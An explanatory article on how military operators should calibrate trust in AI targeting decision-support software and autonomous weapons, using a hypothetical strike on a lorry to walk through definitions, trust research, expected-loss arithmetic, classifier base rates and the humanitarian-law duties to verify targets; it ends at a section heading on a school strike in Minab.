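# Appropriate operator trust in autonomous weapons and AI-enabled targeting

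## What the operator decides, and about which systems

Appropriate operator trust in military artificial intelligence (AI) means expecting as much of a targeting system as it can deliver, and relying on it, checking it or refusing it accordingly. This applies to both AI decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems. An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to use force to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. With either system, someone has to judge beforehand how far to rely on it, and a mistake can kill people nobody meant to attack.

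International debate has mostly concerned autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that it has widened because of reports that Israel used decision-support software in Gaza and that such software was also used in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Their study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compares the two technologies.

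### One attack, from detection to strike

Armed forces plan attacks in a repeating series of steps called the targeting cycle. The steps vary between doctrines, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions, including those of NATO and the US Air Force, into four phases: setting goals; identifying and listing targets and choosing a means of attack; carrying out the mission, in which a force finds and attacks the person or object; and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap, and planners often return to an earlier one when they get new information.

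A hypothetical attack shows where people make decisions. A brigade has orders to stop rocket fire on a town. During the night, a surveillance drone films a lorry under some trees beside a farmhouse. Decision-support software matches the lorry's outline to that of a rocket launcher, links it to a radio signal from the same grove the evening before, and places it fourth on a list of suggested targets. An intelligence analyst must then decide whether the lorry is the right target. A farm lorry carrying irrigation pipe has much the same outline from above. She can ask for another drone pass, look for scorch marks in the field, or try to find out who sent the radio signal.

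If she passes the lorry on, the file reaches the commander who may authorise the attack. The commander must decide whether the attack is lawful and what harm it would do to the farmhouse and anyone asleep in it. These two judgements affect each other, and both depend on what the analyst found, but getting one of the three right does not settle the others. Even if the lorry is a launcher, the attack may still be unlawful because the only bomb available would bring the house down on a family.

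Suppose the commander approves a strike by a small drone with a camera, and the drone reaches the grove forty minutes later. By then the lorry has moved ten metres and a bicycle is leaning against its wheel. The operator is the last person who can notice that the object on the screen may not be the one the commander approved, or that somebody is standing next to it. So the operator faces all three questions again, with less time and a narrower view. After the explosion, another drone films the wreck. If the lorry was full of pipe, somebody needs to record that, because a record of past hits and misses is one of the few ways the next analyst can judge how good the software is.

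"The operator" is a simplification. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission as having a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. A strike by one small drone on one target therefore involves three to six people.

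International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, sets the standard for their answers through three main rules. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

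### Proposing a target, or selecting one after activation

In the attack on the lorry, the software only made a suggestion. Decision-support systems can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict developments such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action. Blanchard and Bruun note that one system may do any or all of these, and they find current or near-future uses in every phase of targeting after the setting of goals. Such software can flag a person as a potential target because his pattern of life resembles that of existing suspects. It can also track a target, help to choose a munition, or estimate the damage afterwards. They call the harm from an error indirect because a civilian whom the software has wrongly marked as a fighter is harmed only if a person accepts the output and acts on it.

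The brigade might instead have a munition that can circle over an area until its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, the set of sensed features that the weapon treats as marking a target. The commander activates it over farmland for ninety minutes, with a profile for rocket launchers. Nobody chooses the lorry by the farmhouse as a target, but the weapon attacks it if it fits the profile, even if nobody in the brigade knows it is there.

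People have to answer the same three questions before the target appears, and they have to answer them about a class of objects, a place and a period of time. How often does a load of pipe fit the profile? What else in this farmland might fit it before the ninety minutes are up? Who is likely to be near such a vehicle at that hour? Blanchard and Bruun describe the human decision as a generalised one, made in advance, which the weapon applies to a particular target during the attack. An error by the weapon leads directly to harm unless something interrupts it. Some designs let an operator supervise and override the weapon, but it can function without one.

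Militaries want autonomous weapons and decision-support software for different reasons, which affect how much checking is possible. Autonomous weapons offer reach, persistence and speed, and can keep working when an enemy jams the communication link. But a commander who chooses such a weapon because there is no link also gives up the chance to correct it. Decision-support software is attractive when there is more data than analysts can read. An analyst can check any single entry on the list the software produces, but can hardly check all the data behind it.

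The same equipment can fall on either side of the line. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without that decision. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from cases like this that the distinction depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements at least as much as on the hardware. An operator who has learned how far to rely on a Patriot in manual mode therefore still has to learn how far to rely on it in auto-fire.

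### How the definitions differ

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Much of the discussion relies on two definitions. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets US policy, applies the term to a weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon in its 2021 position as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun draw on the ICRC's definition for their own wording.

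The two cores are nearly the same, and the differences are in borderline cases. Both cores depend on what the human does, and neither requires the weapon to contain any AI.

A landmine applies force to whatever triggers it with no further human act, so some writers class it as an autonomous weapon. But the US directive excludes mines, along with cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

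A larger difference is that the US directive also defines a semi-autonomous weapon system, a category the ICRC's short formula lacks. Such a system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. For these, the directive relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only what the operator selected will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Whether such a missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on a forecast of where things will be after firing. Under the ICRC's formula alone, one could argue that the same missile selects its own target. Whatever the legal label, operators have reason to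 care about the forecast, because their claim to have chosen the target depends on its accuracy.

The American wording may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. CSIS wants the update to cover software as well as munitions. It argues that people still read the definition as applying to the drone or missile, although the programs that fuse sensor feeds and assign targets to drones can already select targets in the directive's sense, and will soon do so with no operator involved. Its proposed definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets after activation, whether it sits inside a munition or commands one. This would bring some of what people now call decision support under the rules for weapons, but it would not settle how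 to treat a program that only makes recommendations to a person who nearly always agrees.

Even careful writers use these labels inconsistently. The same CSIS paper states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform, and a few pages later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, recommends stating which functions of the system are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will hold in operational practice. This takes more work than applying a label, but it is much closer to what an operator needs to know.

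### Why the "loop" says little about the decision

Much public discussion uses another vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service matches it to the US categories as follows. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only what an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the operator can monitor the weapon and halt it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages without further intervention. (The directive itself counts the supervised kind as autonomous too.)

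Officials use the phrases more loosely. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. The text is unpublished, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carries the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes an expected move from current "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". A person could initiate an action, select a target or be present for critical decisions without doing either of the others.

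Even if each phrase had one fixed meaning, it would only describe a person's place in a process. It would leave out how long the person had to decide, what information appeared on the screen, whether any of it came from outside the system, and whether the person could realistically say no. An analyst who clears forty suggested targets an hour, looking only at the images the software attached, is in the loop. A commander who spends a morning studying traffic in a valley before activating a weapon over it for twenty minutes is out of the loop once the weapon is flying. Yet the analyst's decisions are probably no better than the commander's. A supervisor "on the loop" can halt an attack, but that power is useful only if the display reveals the error while there is still time to act.

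Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue against the view that decision support merely assists. Drawing on reports of Israel's use of such systems since October 2023, they argue that the software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that it can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The facts are open to dispute because the case rests on reported use. The conceptual argument is harder to dispute, because software that determines which lorries anyone looks at has shaped the decision before the operator begins to make it.

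US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. On that view, a person can exercise judgment when activating the weapon without controlling it afterward, and the quality of that judgment depends on what the person knew.

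### Who knows what

Nobody in the process knows everything that bears on the three questions.

Developers know what the system learned from, or which features they wrote into its target profile. They also make some targeting decisions long before any war, by choosing what types of object the system will recognise. They often know of weaknesses as well. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of ten officials involved in building ten military AI weapons and tools. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten officials are a small sample from more than 300 projects, some of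 them at an early stage. Still, developers who do not know whether their system will be monitored cannot count on learning how it performs in the field.

Testers have seen how often the system failed and under which conditions, while a developer may have only a theory of where it will fail. The testers' knowledge is limited to the terrain, weather and enemy tricks that the tests included, and it becomes outdated as the software and the battlefield change.

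The legal reviewer examines a weapon before a force acquires or modifies it and asks whether its intended use can comply with the law. The reviewer knows which uses were found acceptable and on what assumptions, but the commander and any legal adviser on the day must judge specific cases, such as the lorry by the farmhouse. Reviewers also rely on information from others and sometimes have little time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memorandum US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 asks for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information.

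An intelligence analyst knows how old a radio intercept is, whether an informant has been wrong before, and whether two apparently separate reports share a source. A confidence score seldom shows any of this. The commander knows the attack's purpose and expected advantage, what other forces are doing nearby, and what other means are available. The revised US doctrine holds commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of action in their area and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use.

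The operator has the latest view of the scene, or of the weapon's status if the scene isn't visible, and may be the only person who sees the bicycle. But the operator did not build the system, probably never saw the full test results, and may see the intelligence only as a marker on a map. The operator learns most of the reasons for relying on the machine secondhand, through training, procedures and the display.

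## What it means to trust a weapon system correctly

Trust is an operator's expectation that a system will do what is needed in a situation where its failure would have serious consequences. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever the operator believes about it. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs the task under the conditions of use. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness for that task and those conditions.

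Other writers use the words differently. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for people who test US military systems, reports more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology. Some define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and others as the state of depending on somebody. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that researchers still use, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. It borrows a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances permit. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than the machine saves.

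### How trust, reliance and trustworthiness come apart

Suppose that when the software marks a vehicle as a rocket launcher, it is right 95% of the time in open desert, where its makers tested it, but only 70% of the time in wooded farmland. An analyst who has seen only the desert results expects 95% in the farmland too, so she trusts the software too much there. But if her brigade requires a second drone pass before any file goes to the commander, she does not rely on the software, and her mistake may do no harm.

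A colleague's trust is calibrated because he knows how accurate the software is over farmland and expects 70 of every 100 proposals to be correct. But his superior wants forty decisions an hour, so he passes every proposal on. He relies on the software more than he trusts it, and about 30 of every 100 vehicles he passes on are misidentified.

The opposite failure is to reject a machine that works. An analyst in the desert who remembers a bad earlier product might ignore the list and search the images by eye, missing launchers that the software had found. Researchers call this disuse, and their term for inappropriate reliance is misuse. In a civilian example from Lee and See, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

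Trust can also match a system by luck. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a stricter standard, under which the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. Someone who thinks all computers are right about 70% of the time has the correct expectation of software that is right about 70% of the time in farmland, but his opinion won't change when an update makes the software better or worse.

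To trust a system appropriately, an operator must therefore have a calibrated expectation of it and act on that expectation as the evidence, the stakes and the law require. The colleague who passes everything on meets only half of this standard.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

An operator can judge a system correctly on average but misjudge it in a critical engagement. Lee and See therefore distinguish calibration from two finer properties, resolution and specificity.

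Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in capability. Suppose a dust storm cuts the software's accuracy in the desert from 95% to 60%, but the accuracy the analyst expects falls only from 95% to 90%. She has noticed the dust, but her trust has poor resolution because a large drop in accuracy has lowered her expectation only slightly.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. The software that flagged the lorry might be good at matching outlines but bad at linking vehicles to radio signals. An analyst who trusts the whole system equally will then trust those links too much. An analyst whose trust has high functional specificity judges the two functions separately, as a Patriot operator might judge the manual and auto-fire modes. Trust with high temporal specificity changes when conditions do, for instance when an enemy starts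 jamming.

The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* presents a survey in which US service members expressed more trust in military AI when its use was non-lethal, when humans supervised it, and when it rarely misidentified targets. These were opinions about types of system, so they do not show whether the same people would notice if a real system got worse.

People who readily trust machines do not necessarily calibrate their trust poorly. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment with automation of constant reliability, in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See cautiously suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. If so, a force could not solve the problem of poorly calibrated trust by recruiting sceptics.

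Lee and See also divide the information that can support trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does and has done, such as its record of hits and misses. Process is how it works. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether the current use fits their intent. Knowledge of process is especially useful in unfamiliar conditions. The analyst can't predict much about how the system will perform over farmland from its record of hits in the desert. But if she knows the software matches outlines from above, she can predict that it will mistake a load of pipe for a launcher, even if nobody has tested it on pipe.

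### Roff and Danks's argument

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers need this deeper kind of understanding before they can trust a truly autonomous weapon, and that they currently have no way to acquire it. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, set out the steps.

For ordinary equipment such as a rifle, "thin" trust, which rests on predictable and reliable behaviour in known contexts, is plausibly enough, because a soldier needs to know only what the rifle will do. But even with simple devices, predictable behaviour does not guarantee predictable results. A landmine may go off every time something presses on it, yet the person who laid it does not know who will step there. Thin trust in a device is therefore safe only when the operator also knows the setting in which it will operate.

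Roff and Danks argue that soldiers need "thick" trust in one another, which means knowing why a comrade acts as well as what the comrade usually does, because battles change quickly and training cannot cover every situation. They distinguish this from trust based on predictable behavior a little too sharply, because soldiers also depend on strangers. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of what they know about the individual. Institutions can therefore provide some of the confidence that would otherwise have to come from personal knowledge.

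The next premise is that a weapon worth calling autonomous will not be strongly predictable in war. Roff and Danks use "autonomous" more narrowly than the US directive does. Their weapon recognises and responds to changes of context and plans beyond its immediate goal. According to the slides, such weapons are probably in the near future. A munition that circles over farmland with a fixed target profile is autonomous under the directive, but it does neither of these things.

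The premise is convincing for weapons that do plan, but predictability comes in degrees. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher Danks said that what matters is how predictable the system is given what the person deploying it knows. Better information could therefore make the same weapon more predictable. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* responds differently, arguing that unpredictability restricts how, when and where a force may use such weapons but does not support a blanket conclusion about them.

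Roff and Danks infer from this unpredictability that soldiers need thick trust, which is based on the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions. But thin trust may be enough if the task is limited, for example if the commander activates the weapon for twenty minutes over a valley she has studied. Limiting the task sacrifices some of the reach and persistence that made the weapon attractive. The method also fails if conditions change within the limits. Danks said that developers are good at making systems reliable in particular contexts, but that such systems are not necessarily good at recognising when the context has changed.

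Another difficulty is that these weapons, as the slides concede, lack human beliefs, desires and reasons, so it is hard to see how a soldier could trust a weapon for values it may not have. Trust based on a weapon's dispositions is easier to understand. If a weapon breaks off whenever two of its sensors disagree, for example, an operator who knows this can predict what it will do in a situation nobody tested, much as the analyst could predict the mistake about the pipe. The argument therefore establishes that operators need understanding that carries over to new conditions, but not that this understanding has to resemble trust between people.

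The last premise is that soldiers lack it, because current ways of buying, training with and deploying weapons rule it out. Governments can change this more readily than any of the other premises. The slides suggest a specialised "handler" for the weapon, joint training with the whole unit, and a development process through which everyone comes to understand the system. British policy has since moved in this direction. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card produced with the UK's defence laboratory, describes a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive that requires suitably qualified personnel, understandable systems and continuous assessment. But the US Government Accountability Office's survey of officials suggests that a requirement is only a start.

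### Moral trust and the handler

Thick trust between soldiers includes confidence that a comrade will behave decently. Psychologists have tried to separate this from confidence in competence. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a questionnaire designed to do so. The version in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) has 16 items in four groups. The "reliable" and "capable" groups make up performance trust, and the "sincere" and "ethical" groups make up moral trust.

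Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, distinguishes how reliably a weapon system strikes its targets from whether it accounts for civilian harm. A system might reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without accounting for nearby civilians. Another might strike less reliably because its designers made it hold back when the expected civilian harm is high. A single score for trustworthiness would hide this difference. Trust also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while a regular unit fighting a similar army might trust the same drone.

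The distinction is useful, but calling a machine "ethical" can mislead. Software holds back near a farmhouse because people designed or trained it to, and testers can measure how often it does. The moral trust that remains is better placed in the people who chose the design and the commander who uses it. Wood himself finds the word awkward for a machine, and doubts that an AI could be sincere.

One proposal is that military personnel should think of themselves as handlers of opaque or autonomous AI, like the handlers of combat dogs. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles, presents trust in autonomous weapons as binary: tools need only be reliable and predictable, while moral agents must meet a higher threshold. A dog fits neither description. Its handler cannot see into its mind but learns when it is likely to misbehave.

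Wood proposes involving handlers while the AI is still in training. They would learn what data it trains on and what mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether to "take off the leash" and halt any strike that risked too much harm to civilians. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A mistake by one dog usually stays with that dog, but a fault in networked software can spread across many weapons. Machines fail because of programming errors, jamming or poisoned data rather than fear, so handlers have to watch for different signs. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood repeats a press account of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

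The weakest part of the proposal is its reliance on the handler's "gut feelings". Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist might, but a footnote adds that owners are not always as successful at predicting what the animals will do. Trusting more while predicting less well looks a lot like overtrust. Dogs also change slowly, whereas a software update can change a system overnight and leave the handler with a feel for the old version. The strongest part is the advice to try to break the system before depending on it, because this gives handlers evidence as well as familiarity.

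### A rule for when to check

Comparing expected losses can help the analyst decide whether to ask for another drone pass over the lorry. Let *p* be the chance that the proposal is right and *L* the loss from a wrong strike. Making a check causes a loss of *c*. The check catches an error with probability *d*, but it also rejects a true target with probability *r*, which causes a loss of *M*.

Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With a check, the analyst pays *c*, still suffers the errors that the check misses, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*, and sometimes loses a true target, which adds *prM*. Subtracting one total from the other gives the rule. Check when

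(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c* + *prM*

Take some invented numbers: *d* = 0.8, *L* = 100, *c* = 1, *r* = 0.05 and *M* = 10.

| Chance that the proposal is right (*p*) | Expected loss that a check prevents | Expected loss that a check causes | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.0 | 1.475 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.495 | No |

Skipping the check becomes the better choice when *p* is above about 0.981, so a small error in the analyst's expectation can lead her to choose wrongly. If the true figure is 0.95 and she believes it is 0.99, she skips the check and loses 2.525 units per proposal on average. If the true figure is 0.99 and she believes it is 0.95, she checks needlessly and loses 0.695. With these numbers, the loss from overtrust is more than three times the loss from distrust.

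Specificity matters just as much. An overall accuracy of 99% might combine 99.9% accuracy on 900 proposals in the open with 91% accuracy on 100 proposals under trees. About nine of the ten errors would then occur under trees. A check there prevents an expected loss of 7.2 and causes one of 1.455, so it is well worth making, but an analyst who knows only the overall figure would skip it.

The check also has to catch enough errors to outweigh the loss it causes. If she only looks again at the image the software attached, *d* might be only 0.1. At *p* = 0.95, such a check prevents a loss of 0.5 but causes a loss of 1.475. With the other numbers unchanged, a check prevents more loss than it causes once it catches about 30% of errors. A weak check is therefore a reason to find a better one that uses information from outside the system, rather than to stop checking.

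The result for *p* = 0.99 shows why calibration alone does not satisfy a legal duty. Out of 1,000 proposals, ten are wrong, and checking all 1,000 would catch eight of the ten. Under the rule, the analyst should not check them, because the checks would add 1,000 units of loss and the wrongly rejected launchers another 495, while avoiding eight wrongful strikes would save only 800. She may be perfectly calibrated, expecting 99 proposals in 100 to be right and finding that they are. But the legal rule of precautions applies to each target, and an average over 1,000 vehicles does not establish that this lorry is a launcher. If another drone pass is feasible, she must still ask for it.

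The burden of a check can affect whether it is feasible, for instance if waiting would let the launcher fire on the town, but feasibility is a separate question from whether the expected benefit outweighs that burden. The arithmetic also depends on *L*, which nobody can measure, because nobody can determine from test data how many drone passes the life of a family is worth. If *L* were 187 instead of 100, checking would be worthwhile even at *p* = 0.99. The rule is more useful for deciding where to do more checking than the law requires, or what to check first when time is short.

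### Objections to the concept of trust

Some critics think "trust" is the wrong word for a tool, because a tool cannot betray anyone and talk of trusting it may encourage people to credit it with intentions. Galliott (2018), in *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems*, objects that military leaders have treated the relationship between soldier and robot as a trust problem with a largely technical solution. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, notes that states negotiating about these weapons talk about human control instead, and that regulatory discussions almost never mention relying on trust.

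Control is a better aim than trust wherever people can have it. But a commander who limits a munition to ninety minutes over one area still trusts it, in the sense of expecting the timer to work and the target profile to match only the targets it should. This kind of trust implies nothing about the machine's motives. Avoiding the word "trust" would not remove the attitude, because people respond to technology socially, as Lee and See report, and their expectations affect what they do.

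A political objection is that talk of trust sidelines questions about who will use these systems against whom, and for what purpose. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) makes this case using British, American and Australian military documents, arguing that the language of trust helps to get the technology adopted. Some evidence for this comes from King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021), which describes trust among the armed forces as underdeveloped and discusses how to close "trust gaps", although low trust in a weak system is not a gap that needs closing. Razin and Alexander warn that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, and say that testers should aim for calibration instead.

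Calibration partly addresses this objection, because it sometimes requires operators to trust a system less or refuse to use it. But an operator could judge every target correctly in a war that should never have started. Appropriate trust is a standard for using a system well, and people still have to argue separately about whether to use it at all.

The objection that matters most in practice is about measurement. Benk and Sokol point out that researchers often measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by how frequently people agree with an AI and follow it. Suppose software proposes 100 vehicles as targets and is right about 95, and an analyst rejects five at random and accepts the rest. Her rate of agreement matches the software's accuracy, but on average she accepts 4.75 of the five errors and rejects 4.75 true targets. A better test would record which proposals she rejected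 and how serious each mistake was, as the rule above does.

Benk and Sokol would object that such a test works only when the options, the goals and the correct answers are already settled. They describe a hiker who follows an AI's correct advice about the shortest path and is injured when a storm hits on a slope without shelter. The advice was accurate, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. In targeting, their criticism applies more to judging whether the expected harm to the people in the farmhouse would be excessive than to judging whether the lorry is a launcher. What the lorry is remains a matter of fact, even if nobody ever learns the answer, but whether the harm would be excessive depends on a value judgement that cannot be scored from a record of past hits.

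## Validating a proposed target

Target validation means confirming, before an attack, that the system has identified a proposed target correctly and that the force is permitted to attack it. The analyst has to establish the identity, location and present function of the lorry by the farmhouse, and how current her information is. The vehicle could be a rocket launcher or a farm lorry carrying pipe. To establish its location, she has to confirm that the vehicle she examined is the one at the coordinates in the file.

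A building's function can change while its appearance stays the same. A barracks that has become a refugee shelter may look exactly as it did before when seen from above. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on attacks, therefore defines a military objective partly by the advantage that destroying it offers "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building's past use is at most a clue to whether it is a military objective now.

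The other three answers depend on how current the information is. The radio signal from the grove is a day old and the drone footage a few hours old, but the map that marks the farmhouse as empty could date from before the war. A missile can hit the exact building identified in the file even if the file describes what the building was ten years ago.

### Vetting, validation and positive identification

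US doctrine divides this work into stages and uses the word "validation" for only part of it. In the 2013 edition of Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting*, vetting assesses the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Validation then asks whether a vetted target serves the commander's objectives and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. (The Pentagon has not published its April 2026 revision, so the current wording may differ.)

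Another standard is positive identification. An instruction on no-strike lists and collateral damage from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff defines it as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. The object's function and location must both be clear.

In the attack on the lorry, the analyst would vet the radio signal and the outline match, and the commander's staff would validate the target. When the drone arrived, its operator would look for the vehicle described in the file. But an operator who has only a grainy picture and a description can confirm little more than the vehicle's identity. If the analyst mistook pipe for a launcher, the operator will probably see the pipe where she reported a launcher and repeat her mistake.

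A classifier's confidence score measures how strongly an image or signal fits a label the software has learned. It can't replace any of these stages because it doesn't show whether the informant was honest, whether the commander needs the target destroyed, or whether the vehicle is still there.

### The duty to verify and the rules on doubt

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do "everything feasible to ..." that the objectives are military and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking them. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The duty therefore does not require certainty, but it requires more of forces with more time and resources, such as a brigade with a spare drone and an hour to wait, than of a patrol under fire.

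If attackers still doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires them to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, they must presume that it is not.

Article 52(3) applies more clearly to a school than to the lorry. Everyone may agree that a building is a school and doubt only whether soldiers are using it, but the analyst is unsure what the lorry is. She has a duty to verify the target either way.

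Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it said it understood Article 50(1) to apply only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information. A low threshold would rule out most attacks, because some doubt nearly always remains, while a high one would let a commander act on weak evidence.

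The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and for years the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision reversed this position, and commanders must now presume that the law protects people and objects from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

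The American wording leaves open how strong that information has to be. An old database entry that lists a building as a barracks does, in a sense, "indicate" a military objective. The presumption therefore gives the people inside little protection unless someone also checks the entry's age and takes feasible steps to verify it.

### What a flag is worth

When a screen shows a score of 0.95 for a launcher, the chance that the vehicle is one can be much lower than 95%. Neural networks often produce scores that are higher than their accuracy justifies. Even a score that was accurate in testing can be badly wrong in the field if launchers are much rarer there than in the test images.

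Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. A classifier correctly flags 95% of the military objects (95) and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 civilian objects (198). Only 95 of its 293 flags, or 32%, are correct. Both error rates are low, but there are so many civilian objects that 2% of them outnumber all the military ones.

If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were military, the same classifier would flag 950 of them and 180 civilian objects, so 84% of its flags would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of military and civilian objects, 98% would be correct. An operator who is told only the 98% figure might use the classifier in a place where two out of three flags are wrong, even though its error rates are the same as in the test.

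The share can also fall during a campaign. If air strikes destroy half of the 100 military objects and nothing else changes, only about 19% of new flags will be right. An analyst who learned in the first week how far to rely on the software would by then rely on it too much.

A second check can make up much of the difference. Suppose every flagged object goes to a reviewer who uses information from outside the system, and who passes 95% of true targets and 20% of false ones. In the first case the share of passed targets that are right is

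(95 × 0.95) / (95 × 0.95 + 198 × 0.20) = 90.25 / 129.85 ≈ 70%

| Military objects among 10,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Share right | Share right after an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 293 | 95 | 32% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 1,130 | 950 | 84% | 96% |

Even at 70%, three in ten of the objects that pass are not military. Another check of the same quality, independent of both the classifier and the first reviewer, would raise the figure to about 92%, but the classifier and the two reviewers together would have missed or rejected about 14 of the 100 real targets. The law doesn't set a percentage at which doubt ends. But where military objects are rare, most of the doubt remains after a flag, which is mainly a reason to look at the object.

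### Why a check needs its own information

The calculation assumes that the reviewer approves only 20% of the objects that the classifier wrongly flagged. A force could easily underestimate this rate by testing reviewers on ordinary civilian vehicles. The 198 wrongly flagged vehicles are the ones that look most like launchers from above, and a person who studies the same image will see the same likeness.

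Suppose three-quarters of the false flags would fool the reviewer too, and she passes 20% of the rest. Then about 158 of the 198 get through, and the share of flags that are correct rises only from 32% to 36%. She may be as careful and skilled as the reviewer in the earlier example, but her check adds little because it tends to fail on the same objects as the classifier.

Using a different sensor or database doesn't guarantee an independent check. A good decoy can fool both a camera and a radar, and two intelligence reports may come from one informant. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. According to testimony to Congress that July by George Tenet, then director of the CIA, none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's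 correct location, so checking another of them would not have helped.

To check the lorry independently, an operator would use a source the software did not rely on and look for evidence that distinguishes a launcher from a load of pipe. This could be scorch marks in the field or a report from someone who had driven past.

### The strike on the school in Minab

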